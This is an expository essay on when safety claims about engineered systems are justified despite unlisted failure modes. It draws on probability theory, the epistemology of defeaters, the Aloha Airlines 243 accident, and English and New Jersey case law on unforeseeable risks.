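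A search for failure modes meets the fifth condition only if it would have been more likely to find one if there were more of them. If the engineers at Thule never considered objects beyond the atmosphere, they would have missed fifty such objects as easily as one, so finding none was no evidence that none existed.

The second condition is doubtful for complicated systems, which tend to have more failure modes and be harder to search. This may not defeat the argument, because Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general version of the theorem that does not require the number of alternatives to be independent of the difficulty.

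The first condition fails if engineers repair what they find. Unlike discovering a rival to a theory, which leaves the theory unchanged, discovering a failure mode usually leads someone to change the design. If the second team had found all five modes and the engineers had fixed them, they could have been 99 percent confident in the pump, compared with 93.6 percent after finding nothing. A search that finds problems can therefore justify more confidence in the repaired system than an equally good search that finds none. This assumes that the repairs work and that the team found everything.

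Not everyone accepts the argument, even for science. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it can convince only people who already believe that a theory can gain support without empirical tests. Dawid, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, responds to a different objection, that the argument strongly supports a theory only if people choose their starting probabilities to suit it. He argues that the probabilities it needs are plausible in a successful research field.

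That reply brings the argument closer to Stanford's, since both reason from past record. Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the number of alternatives from the record of similar theories. If theories from the same research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few good alternatives to them, and there may be few to the next one. Stanford draws on the occasions when people missed something. For a list of failure modes, the relevant record is how well the search method has found failures before, and there may be no such record for a new kind of machine.

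### Adding a new failure mode

Someone may later think of a failure mode that was not on the list. Bayes' theorem only redistributes probability among possibilities that already have some, so it doesn't determine how much the new failure mode should get or which other possibilities that probability should come from.

The best-known proposal comes from two economists, Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. It requires the ratios among the old possibilities to stay the same. If A and B are two old possibilities that exclude each other, P is a person's probability before the discovery and P⁺ is their probability afterwards, then

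P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

If a tenant thinks noisy neighbours are twice as likely as quiet ones, and then realises that the landlord might sell the flat, that realisation presumably shouldn't change the ratio.

In the pump example, the initial probabilities are 0.90 for safe, 0.06 for the known battery fault and 0.04 for the catch-all. An engineer then realises that radio signals might interfere with the dose, and assigns this new failure mode a probability of 0.10. That leaves 0.90 for everything else, so she multiplies each old probability by 0.9. Alternatively, she could take the new mode's probability out of the catch-all and leave the other probabilities alone. It could then be no more than 0.04, and is 0.03 in the last column.

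| | Before | Everything scaled down | Taken from the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Battery fault | 0.06 | 0.054 | 0.06 |
| Radio interference | not considered | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Something else | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.01 |

"Safe" remains 15 times as likely as "battery fault" in both cases. But the engineer becomes less confident that the pump is safe if she scales everything down, while her confidence doesn't change if she draws on the catch-all.

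The right calculation depends on what "something else" meant. If it meant every other way the pump could fail, it already included radio interference. Steele and Stefánsson point out that in such cases the discovery only divides up an old possibility, so reverse Bayesianism itself requires the catch-all's total to stay the same. Scaling everything down makes sense if the catch-all was narrower, for instance if the engineer meant only other mechanical and electrical faults inside the pump. If the catch-all did include radio interference and she still wants to give that a probability of 0.10, she has to admit that 0.04 was too low for the catch-all. Her total for failures outside the original list then rises from 0.04 to 0.136.

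### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule because a new possibility can change the significance of existing evidence. In one example, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, go into your best friend's house, and you conclude they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although you were already aware of both possibilities. Similarly, an engineer who had blamed the battery for unexplained shutdowns should blame it less once she learns that radio signals could have caused them.

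Steele and Stefánsson also quote an example from Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020). Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Tails should stay at 0.5, and the lion should fall to make room for Stonehenge. But reverse Bayesianism requires heads to stay as likely as tails and as likely as the lion. All three therefore stay at 0.5, which leaves no probability for Stonehenge.

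This happens with failure modes whenever people know the overall failure rate better than they know the causes. Suppose a hospital's records show that one pump in 20 stops each year, and its engineers attribute every stop to the battery. They then discover that the software can freeze. The discovery doesn't make the pumps less reliable, so the probability assigned to software freezes should come only from the probability assigned to battery failures. Scaling down all the existing probabilities would wrongly lower the probability that a pump keeps running.

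Several people have tried to repair the rule. Steele and Stefánsson describe conditions under which the ratios stay fixed, essentially that the discovery favours neither of the old possibilities over the other. They admit that these conditions guarantee the result by logic alone, so they help to identify the easy cases but give no guidance in the hard ones. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction on the rule gives the right results. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes treating her examples in two stages, in which people first revise their view of what is possible and then assign probabilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. According to Pettigrew, epistemologists still have no satisfactory account of how probabilities should change when people think of something new. Before using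 the rule, an engineer should therefore ask whether the new failure mode explains anything she had attributed to an old one.

### A surprise as evidence about the search

The catch-all shrinks in both columns of the pump table, from 0.04 to 0.036 in one and to 0.01 in the other. That seems wrong if the engineer believed her list was nearly complete. Finding that she had missed radio interference is evidence that she searched badly, and a bad search has probably missed other things. Steele and Stefánsson write that past surprises are a guide to where people should expect more surprises.

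Discovering an unlisted failure mode can greatly increase the probability that should be left for others. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that her search for failure modes was good and a 20 percent chance that it was poor. The catch-all, meaning the probability left for unlisted failures, should be 0.02 if the search was good and 0.12 if it was poor, so the weighted average is 0.04. Suppose also that the chance of an unlisted failure mode coming to light within a year is 10 percent if the search was good and 60 percent if it was poor. If one does, the probability that the search was poor rises from 20 to 60 percent. If that mode accounted for only a little of the unlisted risk, the catch-all for what remains should double to 0.08.

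The engineer could leave less probability for unknown failures if there were reason to think that exactly one failure mode was missing from the list. An investigator who knows that a single cause is behind a series of shutdowns can stop looking when she finds it. The missile-warning network, by contrast, kept giving false alarms from other causes after engineers had stopped the moon from triggering them.

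The possibility of a surprise should also affect the engineer's starting figure. Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle they call Awareness Reflection, which says that if the only change ahead is that a person becomes aware of more possibilities, their probability now should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Someone who expects to be more worried on average after the next discovery should be more worried already. They show that a bookmaker could offer anyone who breaks this rule a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. The engineer's figures pass a similar check. She expects a 20 percent chance of a surprise, which would raise the catch-all to 0.08, and an 80 percent chance of a quiet year, which would lower it to 0.03. These average to 0.04, her starting figure. If she thought a surprise would raise it to 0.08 and a quiet year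 would leave it at 0.04, she should start at 0.048.

How accurate the figure needs to be depends on the decision. Steele and Stefánsson describe a policymaker considering whether to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. She might prefer to go ahead in every scenario she can describe, and still refuse because of outcomes she can't describe. Suppose the project produces 10 units of benefit if one of the listed outcomes occurs and 500 units of harm if something unlisted occurs. If the probability of an unlisted outcome is 0.04, the expected result is a loss of 10.4 units. If it is 0.01, the expected result is a gain of 4.9 units. The expected benefit and harm are equal at a probability of about 0.02, so she only needs some reason to think the probability is above or below 2 percent.

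## Does a failure discovered later show that the earlier claim was unjustified?

An engineer can assign a sensible probability to unlisted failures and still be surprised by one. People then tend to say that nobody should have called the system safe. They may mean that the claim was false, that the people who made it didn't know it was true, or that they lacked good enough reasons for it at the time. A failure can establish one of these without establishing the others.

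A later failure doesn't always show that the claim was false, let alone unjustified. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a part fails on average at most once in a billion flying hours, and the fleet has flown 50 million. If the true rate is one in a billion, there was about a 5 percent chance of at least one failure by now. One failure therefore casts serious doubt on the figure but doesn't refute it. And if a claim covers only a stated use, a failure in some other use doesn't make it false.

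The harder cases are false claims that people made sincerely and on good evidence. Hardly anyone would call such a claim knowledge, because nobody can know something that is false. Philosophers disagree much more about whether the claim was justified.

### Fallible knowledge

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, hold that a safety claim can be justified and still turn out to be false. They argue that someone who calls a system safe based on a safety case claims to know that it is safe, not merely to believe it, but that this knowledge is fallible. The reasons in a safety case justify the conclusion if the process that produced the belief reliably leads to true beliefs, but they don't guarantee it as a mathematical proof would. One of their examples is an AI system that predicts when intensive-care patients can come off a ventilator. A developer who has read and understood its safety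 tests is justified in calling it safe if people who form beliefs that way are usually right.

Kaas and Habli also write that such knowledge claims can turn out to be false, which seems to conflict with the usual view that knowledge must be true. They presumably mean that good reasons don't rule out error. If the ventilator system turns out to be dangerous, the developer never knew that it was safe, but may have been justified in thinking so.

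On this view, one failure shows little about justification, since a process that is right 99 times in 100 is still wrong once. But it is hard to say which process the developer used. Rushby makes this complaint about an early proposal by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which he says only moves the problem to the definition of "reliable process". Reading test results may be a reliable way to judge lifts but not a new kind of machine. After an accident, a defender can describe the process broadly, as "following the industry's procedures", while a critic describes it narrowly, as "testing new aircraft to learn about old ones". Both descriptions may be accurate. A judgement of reliability is fair only if people choose the description without using the outcome.

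### Facts that nobody knew

Some philosophers use "defeater" for a fact, whether or not anybody knows it, while others use it for something in a person's mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these propositional and mental-state defeaters. In the example of the factory visitor who sees widgets that look red, the red lighting is a propositional defeater even before anyone mentions it, and such a defeater can prevent a justified true belief from being knowledge. When the superintendent explains the lighting and the visitor believes him, that new belief is a mental-state defeater, which weakens or removes the justification itself.

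In 1969, Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed a theory of knowledge based on propositional defeaters. They held that a justified true belief is knowledge only if no true statement defeats its justification. According to Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"*, they applied this condition to knowledge that depends on other statements. Practically everything an engineer could claim to know about safety is of that kind.

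Alice looks at a stopped clock and correctly believes that it is two o'clock. On this theory, she doesn't know the time, because she would lose her reason for the belief if she learned that the clock had stopped. She may still be justified, because she hasn't learned this. An inspector could be in the same position if his test could not detect hidden cracks and he happened to approve the only aircraft in the fleet without them.

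The theory adds little when a safety claim was false, since a false claim isn't knowledge. It matters more when the claim was true by luck. Suppose engineers discover a serious flaw in a type of valve after years of use, and then find that by chance none of the valves in their own plant has it. The plant was safe, but nobody knew it. The engineers' earlier claim that the plant was safe may have been justified. But once they learn of the flaw, they can't justifiably repeat the claim until they have checked their own valves.

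A fact that would have made someone doubt a belief should not always count as a defeater. Suppose a witness sees Tom Grabit commit a theft in a library. Tom's mother, who has dementia, has said that his twin was there, but the twin is imaginary. The witness would have doubted his own eyes if he had heard her, yet most people think that he knew who the thief was. Philosophers have tried to exclude such misleading defeaters in two ways. Some require that a genuine defeater not depend on a falsehood, such as the existence of the twin. Others require that no further truth defeat it, which rules out the mother's statement because her dementia defeats it.

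Defeaters can also be misleading. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two samples and reports that an aircraft's bolts failed a strength test. An engineer who reads the report should stop calling the aircraft safe, although the bolts are sound. She has lost her justification for a claim that was true all along, and she regains it when somebody discovers the mix-up. Having to withdraw a safety claim therefore doesn't show that the claim was false or that it was a mistake to make it.

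### Evidence somebody should have had

The philosopher Gilbert Harman described a case in which the missing evidence is within easy reach. Your friend Donald has gone to Italy for the summer. As a trick, he arranges for you to receive letters from San Francisco saying that he is there. You haven't opened them, so you still believe, correctly, that he is in Italy. Harman thought that the unopened letters could prevent this belief from being knowledge. If an airline had left reports of cracks in its aircraft unopened, most people would go further and say that it wasn't justified in calling its fleet safe.

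Sanford Goldberg defends that stronger conclusion in *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016), where he writes that evidence a person should have had can defeat justification. In *Should have known* (2017), he says that a person should have known something when other people have legitimate expectations of her that she could meet only by knowing it, and she does not know it. He argues that this can happen even when her own evidence gave her no way of knowing. For example, passengers expect whoever maintains an aircraft to know about the manufacturer's warnings, and not having been sent them is a poor defence. In *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, however, Goldberg notes that Harman intended his examples to show only a loss of knowledge. Anyone who wants to show a loss of justification needs a further argument.

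Others think that an irresponsible inquiry can still produce a justified belief. *Against normative defeat* treats the alleged cases of defeat as cases of lucky or undeserved justification. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* maintains that justification depends on the evidence a person has, and explains what is wrong in these cases by adding an account of "robust" justification.

Mona Simion raises another objection in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*. She argues that a "should" based on social expectations is too weak, because bad social norms could then set the standard. This is a serious problem for safety claims, because if nobody in an industry expects engineers to read accident reports, an engineer who ignores them would still meet the standard.

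At the opposite extreme, objectivism makes justification depend on facts outside a person's perspective (Littlejohn, 2018, *Objectivism and subjectivism in epistemology*). If a claim must be true to be justified, every false safety claim was unjustified from the start. A later failure that proves a claim false would then also show that it was unjustified, but engineers could not tell beforehand which of their well-supported claims were justified.

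For safety claims, the dispute about missing evidence matters less than it seems to. People who haven't looked for hazards usually know they haven't, so they have a reason to doubt that their list of hazards is complete. They are therefore open to criticism even if only the evidence they have counts. The dispute still matters when people wrongly believe they have searched well, or when somebody else has the evidence and won't share it.

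### Two readings of indefeasibility

Rushby's standard of indefeasibility can be read strictly, to mean that no new information would change the verdict, or leniently, to mean that "we cannot imagine any" such information.

Under the strict reading, a safety case is indefeasible only if its conclusion is true. If a system is unsafe, some fact about it would make people withdraw the claim. A failure that proves the claim false therefore also proves that the case was never indefeasible, however carefully people built it. Rushby notes a close link between indefeasibility and truth. The philosopher Charles Peirce took truth to be what endless investigation would tend to make people believe, and a later writer paraphrased this as what is "indefeasible". Rushby welcomes this agreement, but he had turned to justification because only the omniscient know the truth. Under the strict reading, engineers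 would again need to know the truth to justify a safety claim.

On the lenient reading, an unexpected failure never counts against people who couldn't have imagined it. One way to fix this is to require a thorough search for doubts, rather than only an inability to imagine any. The standard could require, for example, that two teams with different training each spend a month looking for doubts, read every service report on similar machines, and answer every credible doubt they find. An unimaginative team couldn't pass just by failing to think of anything, because it would still have to do the search.

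Rushby describes much of what such a standard needs. He wants several reviewers with different points of view to ask "what if this happens" and "what if that is not true". They can challenge the claim, the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. He also wants engineers to record the challenges and answers. After an accident, an investigator could use that record to find out what people had considered.

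The repair works only if the standard for an adequate search is good. If the standard is just industry custom, Simion's objection applies, and a whole profession can excuse itself for never looking in the right place. A better standard is the search method's past record, if it has one. People also have to set the standard before they know what went wrong, because afterwards they will be tempted to call a search adequate only if it would have found this particular flaw. Nobody has time to follow every lead, and a search that caught this flaw might have missed two others.

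### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu when an 18-foot section of the cabin roof tore away at 24,000 feet. The escaping air swept flight attendant Clarabelle Lansing to her death. The pilots landed on Maui with everyone else alive.

Boeing had designed the aircraft to prevent this. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains that Boeing's engineers divided the metal skin into small panels, with straps around them to stop and redirect cracks. A ruptured panel was supposed to flap open and let the air out without endangering the rest of the fuselage. Boeing tested this by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. The company also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design life, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had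 made only 89,680 flights.

But the fuselage in the long test was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had operated in warm, salty air, and some of the glue between its overlapping metal sheets had failed. Salt water got in and corroded the metal. The rivets took loads that the glue should have carried, and tiny cracks grew from neighbouring rivet holes. These cracks quickly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

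Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by an engineering assumption that was wrong even though people had reasonable and logical grounds for it beforehand. He contrasts it with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident, in which several trivial faults happen to combine. The same combination is unlikely to happen twice, but a false assumption will cause more accidents until somebody corrects it. In 1954, metal fatigue caused a Comet airliner to crash into the sea, and a second Comet broke up from the same cause within months, before anyone had identified the problem.

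Downer argues that engineers can't avoid all epistemic accidents, because no test reproduces every combination of age, climate and manufacturing defect. He says that nobody could have foreseen the Aloha accident and that its warning signs were visible only in retrospect. His later book, *Rational Accidents*, extends the argument to technologies such as nuclear reactors and deep-sea drilling.

The record doesn't fit this description very well. According to *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), corrosion in these glued joints was first reported in 1970. Boeing stopped making the joints that way in 1972 and told airlines to inspect existing ones for corrosion. In 1974 it added inspections for fatigue cracks, before anyone had found one in service. By 1987 inspectors had found cracks in several joints, and Boeing issued an alert that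 covered more of them. The FAA then required airlines to inspect only one pair, partly because that pair was more likely to crack and partly because of the work involved. The joint that failed a year later was not in that pair.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1989) wrote to Aloha's president that the airline had "sufficient information" to have set up a programme to detect and repair the damage. Aloha's staff had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another 737. In November 1987 they inspected a different joint on the aircraft that later failed and missed cracks of roughly 0.09 to 0.13 inches, although the NTSB found that the airline's equipment reliably detected anything over 0.08 inches. One passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded the last flight, but didn't tell the crew.

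The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the airline's failure to detect the damage, and lists failings by the FAA and Boeing as contributing factors. The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989) reports that Joseph Nall, who dissented in the board's 4–1 vote, thought the whole industry shared responsibility for dealing too late with ageing aircraft. The airline's president said there was substantial evidence that the cracks were not detectable, and that Aloha had complied fully with the rules.

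Downer expected some readers to prefer a more conventional explanation of the Aloha accident, which he says he uses as an illustration. He argues more generally that epistemic accidents must exist, because some accidents result from false beliefs and even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain. This doesn't strictly follow, since every false belief that has caused an accident might have been careless, but that would be very surprising given how many machines people have built. He also concedes that people could use the idea to escape blame, and offers no straightforward rule for telling which accidents qualify.

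Downer and the NTSB can both be largely right, because people made claims about the aircraft over about 20 years and the evidence changed during that time. When the 737 was new, Boeing had a plausible theory of how the skin would tear, and tests that agreed with it. Boeing's claim that a rupture would be safe may well have been justified then, though it was false for aircraft with failing glue.

By 1987 the same claim was much harder to defend. Rushby distinguishes evidence that is merely incomplete, as all testing is, from evidence whose basis is wrong, for example because the tested parts differ from those in service. Once the industry knew that the glue was failing, Boeing's tests on well-glued fuselages became evidence of the second kind for the older aircraft. Boeing later retested an old airframe, but its glue was sound too. The FAA nevertheless left the thin fuselage skin out of a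 special inspection programme because it assumed that any dangerous damage would be obvious.

The FAA says that people did not fully understand what the joints' history implied, and that may be true. Perhaps nobody had worked out that many small cracks could join up so fast. Even without knowing that, people could have asked whether tests on sound joints still applied to joints that were coming apart. Until somebody answered that question, the claim lacked much of its earlier support. A safety claim can therefore stop being justified before anyone has described the failure mode.

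Responsibility also depends on who had which evidence. Boeing had reviewed Aloha's maintenance and noted the "deteriorated condition" of the airline's most heavily used 737s. But it preferred to discuss its findings only with the airline, and the FAA inspector responsible for Aloha had no access to them. On Goldberg's account, the inspector's justification for trusting the fleet might depend on whether the public could legitimately expect him to have seen that review.

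### True and false claims, good and bad searches

A safety claim can be true or false whether or not the search behind it was adequate, which gives four possible cases. Suppose engineers have made 1,000 safety claims, 800 after an adequate search and 200 after an inadequate one. Suppose also that 1 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second are false, and that a failure eventually reveals every false claim.

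| | Adequate search | Inadequate search |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim true** | Justified, and usually knowledge (792 claims) | Right by luck, like the landlord whose uninspected lift never hurt anyone (180 claims) |
| **Claim false** | Justified but mistaken, like the inspector of a lift with a flaw too small for any instrument (8 claims) | Unjustified and mistaken, like those who called the Nimrod "safe anyway" (20 claims) |

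The top left cell includes the word "usually" because an unknown fact can still prevent a justified true claim from being knowledge, as in the example of the valves. Philosophers who judge justification only by the evidence a person has might move some claims from the right-hand column to the left, because an engineer may have searched badly while having every reason to think she searched well.

Of the 28 systems that fail, 20 had an inadequate search. Someone who hears only that a system has failed should therefore raise the probability of an inadequate search from 20 percent to about 71 percent. That is a good reason to investigate, but treating every failure as proof of an unjustified claim would be wrong in 8 of the 28 cases. To identify those 8, an investigator has to find out what people did and knew before the failure.

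The 180 true claims in the right-hand column are easier to overlook because nothing goes wrong. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* points out, philosophers since Plato have agreed that being right by luck is not knowledge. A regulator who examined safety cases only after accidents would find 20 of the 200 inadequate searches and miss the other 180.

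## What do courts and regulators require about failures nobody foresaw?

When a failure was unforeseen, courts consider separately whether the defendant took reasonable care and whether the product or workplace was safe. A careful defendant can still have sold something unsafe, and some laws hold the defendant liable even then.

### Invisible cracks

On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. An anaesthetist, Dr Graham, gave each of them a spinal injection, and both were permanently paralysed from the waist down. The hospital had begun to store its sealed glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, because a needle that touched a dirty ampoule could carry germs into the spine. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the England and Wales Court of Appeal accepted that phenol had seeped into two of the ampoules through cracks too fine to see and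 had destroyed the men's nerves.

Graham knew that ampoules could crack and that phenol in the spine would be disastrous, so he inspected each ampoule before using it. It had not occurred to him that liquid could pass through a crack he couldn't see. He had a clear failure criterion but had identified only one failure mode, the visible crack.

The court held that he had not been negligent, because competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not generally know of the risk. The first warning in Britain appeared in a 1951 textbook. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," wrote Lord Justice Denning. He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the textbook's warning could not complain if a court found it negligent. The practice would therefore have been negligent by 1952, even though the glass was no more likely to crack than in 1947.

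The men's lawyer argued that Graham should have had the phenol dyed a deep colour, as some other hospitals did. The defence conceded that this would probably have exposed the leak. Dye has an advantage over inspection for failures nobody has named, because it reveals phenol in the ampoule however the phenol got there. But Graham had never heard of deep dyeing as a precaution, and the only British paper anyone could trace on the storage method did not mention it. Lord Justice Somervell noted that the precaution would have required no more of Graham than "the speaking of a sentence", and inferred that he would have taken it if he had had any idea that it might help. One could also argue that such an easy precaution needed very little foresight to justify it.

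Careless people can also escape liability for harm they could not have foreseen. Denning thought someone at the hospital must have jolted the ampoules. But that person could have expected only to waste some anaesthetic, since a colleague would normally spot a cracked ampoule and throw it away. He concluded that the paralysis was outside the risk the carelessness had created, so the hospital was not liable for it.

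### Whether "safe" changes with time

The standard of care includes some duty to look for dangers. An English judge held in 1968 that an employer must keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge and not be too slow to apply it, and that an employer who knows more than average may have to do more. In 1984 another judge said that employers can be at fault for failing to seek out facts that are not obvious, but that courts should be slow to blame an employer for not going further than other employers.

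Both statements come up in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), a case about noise in the knitting factories of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire. Mrs Baker started work in one of the factories in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years she was exposed to about 85 decibels, which slightly damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice said that noise should not exceed 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, and her employer had kept below that.

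Mrs Baker relied partly on the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make and keep every workplace safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith held that "what is objectively unsafe cannot change with time". On this view, if 85 decibels deafened a worker, her workplace was not safe for her, whatever anyone believed in 1971. The court awarded Mrs Baker two-thirds of £5,000, for the years from 1978 onwards.

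The Supreme Court reversed this decision by three votes to two, with Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissenting. Lord Mance, in the majority, wrote that "there is no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety" and that courts must assess safety objectively but by the knowledge and standards of the time. He objected that Smith's approach would have courts retrospectively apply whatever view of safety was current when they heard the case. He also rejected the idea that one injury is enough to prove a workplace unsafe.

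Smith and Mance differed less about unforeseeable failures than these quotations suggest. Smith accepted that if an employer does not know of a risk, and nobody could reasonably expect him to, it can't be reasonably practicable for him to do anything about it. The employer would therefore escape liability on either view. Smith would say the workplace was unsafe but the employer had an excuse, while Mance would say the workplace was safe.

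The failure mode in Baker's own case was already known. People had known for over a century that loud noise causes deafness, and research published in 1970 allowed experts to estimate how many workers a given noise level would harm. The main change over the following years was in how much hearing loss responsible employers thought acceptable. Mance's phrase "knowledge and standards" covers both discovering a danger, which adds a failure mode, and becoming less willing to tolerate it, which changes the failure criterion.

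Two of the other companies in the litigation, Meridian and Pretty Polly, understood the risks of noise better than most by 1983. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding that they should have protected their workers from the start of 1985, while employers with average knowledge had until 1990. During those five years, whether the same level of noise put an employer in breach of its duty could depend on how well that employer understood the risks.

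The decision also affected workers hurt by hidden defects. In *Larner v British Steel*, a case from the early 1990s, an undetected crack caused a structure to fall on a man, and the Court of Appeal refused to make foreseeability part of the test of safety. O'Leary's *Loud & clear?* says the Supreme Court overruled that long-standing authority. Mance himself rejected such cases only to the extent that they treat safety as independent of current standards.

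Mance also discussed *Marshall v Gotham*, which the House of Lords decided in the same year as *Roe*. A mine roof fell and killed a man because of an unusual geological condition called slickenside, which nobody knew how to detect before a fall. The owner could have propped up every roof in the mine, a precaution that, like the dye, did not depend on identifying the fault. The Lords held that the law did not require this. Lord Reid reasoned that the danger was very rare, and that props would have been costly, far from fully effective and likely to create a false sense of security. Someone who proposes a general precaution against unknown failures therefore has to show that it is worth its cost, which is hard when nobody can say how likely those failures are.

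### Proving a risk without naming the breach

Shaun Riley, an employee of Chargot Limited, died while driving a dumper truck on 10 January 2003 (Horlock and Snarr, *Proving it in reverse*). Prosecutors charged the company and others under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to ensure people's safety so far as is reasonably practicable. The defendants were convicted and appealed to the House of Lords. Their barrister, Richard Lissack, relied on the presumption of innocence. According to the trade magazine SHP, he argued that prosecutors had to identify the specific acts and omissions that broke the law, because the defendants could not answer them otherwise.

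The Lords disagreed. According to WLR Daily's *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), they held that the prosecution need only prove that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury. The employer must then show that it did everything reasonably practicable. Prosecutors can't just assert that such a state of affairs existed. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a digest for criminal lawyers, describes the overriding test as whether the defendants had fair notice of the case against them. The Lords also accepted that prosecutors may need more evidence when nobody has been injured.

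A breach in this sense is something the employer did or failed to do, such as not training a driver, whereas the failure mode might be a truck overturning on a slope. Under *Chargot*, prosecutors do not have to name the breach, but they must still prove a risk. Lord Hope, whose speech Mance quotes in *Baker*, limited this to material risks that "any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". A prosecutor would not meet that test by saying only that the site might be dangerous in some way nobody had thought of.

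An injury usually helps to prove that there was a risk, but before an accident somebody has to describe the danger well enough for the employer to respond. The case settles who must prove what in a criminal trial, but not who should present their argument first when a developer and a critic disagree about a new technology.

### Asbestos and grey teeth

Under strict liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. American courts had to decide whether this extends to a danger that nobody could have discovered when the product was sold. The New Jersey Supreme Court gave conflicting answers within about two years.

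The first case combined six lawsuits by workers who had handled asbestos, some since the 1930s, and by the families of workers who had died. The manufacturers had sold asbestos insulation without a warning. They said that until the 1960s doctors had thought the danger was confined to textile mills, where workers breathed far more dust. The plaintiffs disputed this, and a judge in Texas had already concluded that the industry could be presumed to have known of the danger by the mid-1930s. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the manufacturers were right.

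The manufacturers still lost in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Justice Pashman wrote for the court that they were excusing their conduct, whereas strict liability concerns the product. The product was unsafe, he wrote, and the state of technology at the time "does not change the fact that it was unsafe". A warning would have made it safer at almost no cost, much as seat belts make a car safer.

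Pashman's reasons were mostly practical. Manufacturers can insure themselves and spread the cost through their prices, while the victims of an unknown danger can't. Manufacturers also influence what is discoverable, because knowledge at any time depends partly on how much the industry has spent on safety research. If ignorance were an excuse, a company that paid for less research would have a better defence. A trial about what scientists could have discovered in a given year would also need experts to speculate about the history of science, and Pashman doubted jurors could follow this. He quoted the legal scholar Page Keeton, who asked why a company that must pay for a risk only a genius could have discovered should not also pay for an equally great risk that nobody could have discovered.

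In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held that a drug manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew or should have known about, given the information reasonably available when it sold the drug. Justice Schreiber wrote, "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing." Carol Ann Feldman's teeth were grey because her father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin when she was a small child. The label did not warn of this until the end of 1963.

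That remark also applies to a safety case that lists "something we have not thought of" as a hazard. Such an entry is true, but nobody can use it to decide what to avoid. The remark doesn't fully answer Pashman, though, because he was more concerned with who should pay than with what the company should have printed on the label.

The court in *Feldman* held manufacturers to the standard of an expert in the field. They must keep up with research and may have to test their products. In areas such as public health, the court also expected them to seek out information about how people use their products. Complaints from doctors or patients can be enough to require a warning before any study has established the cause. A manufacturer that learns of a danger after the sale may have to notify earlier buyers. Most importantly, the manufacturer has to prove that information about the danger was not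 reasonably available, because it knows the field better than an injured customer does.

Lederle would have had difficulty proving that. A researcher had reported in 1956 that drugs in Declomycin's chemical family built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. A 1959 paper described dark stains on the teeth of 40 of 50 children who had taken massive doses. In November 1962 the company itself proposed a warning to the US Food and Drug Administration for all its drugs of this type, but it sold Declomycin without one for another year. The agency contributed to the delay by replying that there was practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin in particular. The court ordered a new trial.

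*Feldman* restricted *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it, and the same court's 1984 order in *In re Asbestos Litigation* confirmed that *Beshada* applied to all pending asbestos cases. A drug company in New Jersey could therefore argue that nobody could have known of a danger, but an asbestos company could not. Neither case clearly involved an unknowable danger. *Feldman* noted that information that could have alerted the asbestos industry may have existed early on, and Lederle knew about the staining for part of the time. As with the Aloha aircraft, there had been earlier reports of a danger described in court as impossible to foresee.

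### The most advanced knowledge anyone could reach

A 1985 European directive on defective products took a middle position. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the producer was at fault. The producer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was released. Lawyers call this the development-risks defence. Some countries thought it gave consumers too little protection, and the directive's preamble, which Lexploria reproduces, allowed member states to refuse it.

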